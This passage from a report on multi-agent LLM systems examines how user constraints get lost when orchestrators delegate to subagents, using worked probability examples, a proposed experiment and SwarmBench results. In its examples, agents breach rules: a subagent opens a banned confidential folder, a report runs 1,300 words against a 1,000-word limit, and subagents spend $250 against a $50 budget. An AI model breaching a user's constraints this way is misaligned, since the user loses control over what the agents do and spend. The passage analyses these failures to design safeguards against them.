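A rule can reach a subagent in its system prompt, in a file the software loads, or in the assignment the orchestrator writes. A rule the user gives only in the chat reaches the subagent only if the orchestrator includes it in the assignment. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal agent system, points out that correct delegation then depends on the orchestrator's wording, because no fixed format ensures that the assignment includes any particular information. The rule can therefore be lost before the subagent starts work, much as it can be lost in a compaction summary. An orchestrator that acts as if its subagents could see the conversation is unlikely to repeat the user's rules.

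No published experiment seems to directly measure how often side constraints reach subagents. *MS-Eval* scores finished tasks and the choice of what to delegate. One of its failure categories covers assignments that don't match the task's requirements, but it doesn't separate side constraints from the goal. Stojanovska and colleagues checked assignments against the user's request for details the orchestrator had added or changed, but not for details it had left out. Their growth-rate prompts asked for figures rounded to one decimal place, so their records could be used to measure how often that rule reached the subagents.

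A fuller test could use side constraints like those Wang and colleagues wrote for their compaction experiments, such as a ban on opening a confidential folder. The experimenter would put one such rule in the user's request, have an orchestrator delegate the work, and check whether each assignment states the rule and whether each subagent follows it. In a second condition, software would add the rule to every assignment. Breaches that disappear in the second condition would be due to the rule being lost in delegation. The experimenter would need to test whether subagents can recall the rule, and compare short and long lists of rules, before counting any remaining breaches as goal neglect.

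### A rule for each part and a rule for the whole

Suppose the online shop's developer wants a report on how five competitors handle late deliveries, and the orchestrator assigns one subagent to each competitor. The developer requires every claim to come from the competitor's own website and limits the whole report to 1,000 words.

The rule about sources is local, because each subagent can follow it and check it using only its own part. The orchestrator can copy it unchanged into all five assignments. If each subagent then follows it 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole report complies about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the orchestrator omits the rule, and that subagents without it always break it. The report's compliance rate then drops to about 70% if an omission always affects all five assignments, or to about 46% if the 10%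 chance applies to each assignment independently. Software that copies local rules automatically would avoid both losses.

The word limit applies to the whole report, so no subagent can check it without knowing what the others write. Copying it unchanged into each subagent's instructions would do little good, since each of the five could write 1,000 words and correctly report that it had kept to the limit.

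The orchestrator can divide the word limit among the subagents so that each has its own limit to follow. If it keeps 150 words for an introduction and conclusion, each subagent gets 170. If the sections average 170 words and vary independently, the report will be too long about half the time. Lowering the target to 150 words per section, with a typical variation of 20 words, would reduce that to about 1%. But subagents that run the same model may all err in the same direction. If each section is 15% over its 150-word target, the report will exceed the limit, at about 1,013 words.

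Dividing the word limit also requires the orchestrator to estimate how much space each competitor needs before any subagent has read the websites. It might do better to collect notes and write the report itself. Either way, the finished report needs a word count, which a program can do reliably. If the report is too long, the orchestrator has to cut text about websites it has never seen, and it may remove a condition that made a claim accurate.

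An orchestrator that can state its 1,000-word limit but delivers 1,300 words may be showing goal neglect. A subagent that receives a copy of that limit and writes 900 words has followed its instructions.

#### Putting the parts together

The orchestrator makes the final check on rules that apply to the whole task, and it does so when combining results, the stage where orchestrators seem weakest. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) had ten models act as orchestrators on 400 problems. A judge model scored how well they divided the work, assigned it and combined the results, and combining got the lowest scores overall.

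In one task, the orchestrator must have subagents download about 11 files on average, choosing the correct versions from many drafts and duplicates. It must then follow a rule that covers the whole task, which is to return a list that exactly matches the files left in the output folder. A subagent can verify its own downloads, but it can't know whether another subagent has left an extra draft behind.

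GPT-5.4 scored 87.8 on this task, and the other orchestrators scored between 21.7 and 79.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model Gao and colleagues tested both as an orchestrator and alone. It scored 34.3 as an orchestrator and 40.1 alone, although it did better as an orchestrator on six of the eight tasks. The difference is small for 50 problems, and the scores don't show how many errors came from the final list.

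Checking at the end is too late for some whole-task rules. If the developer allows the agents to spend $50 on market reports, five subagents that each see an unspent budget of $50 could spend $250 before the orchestrator adds up the bills. The orchestrator could give each subagent $10, but then none of them could buy a $30 report. A payment tool that keeps one running total for all the subagents would enforce the $50 limit and still let one of them buy that report.
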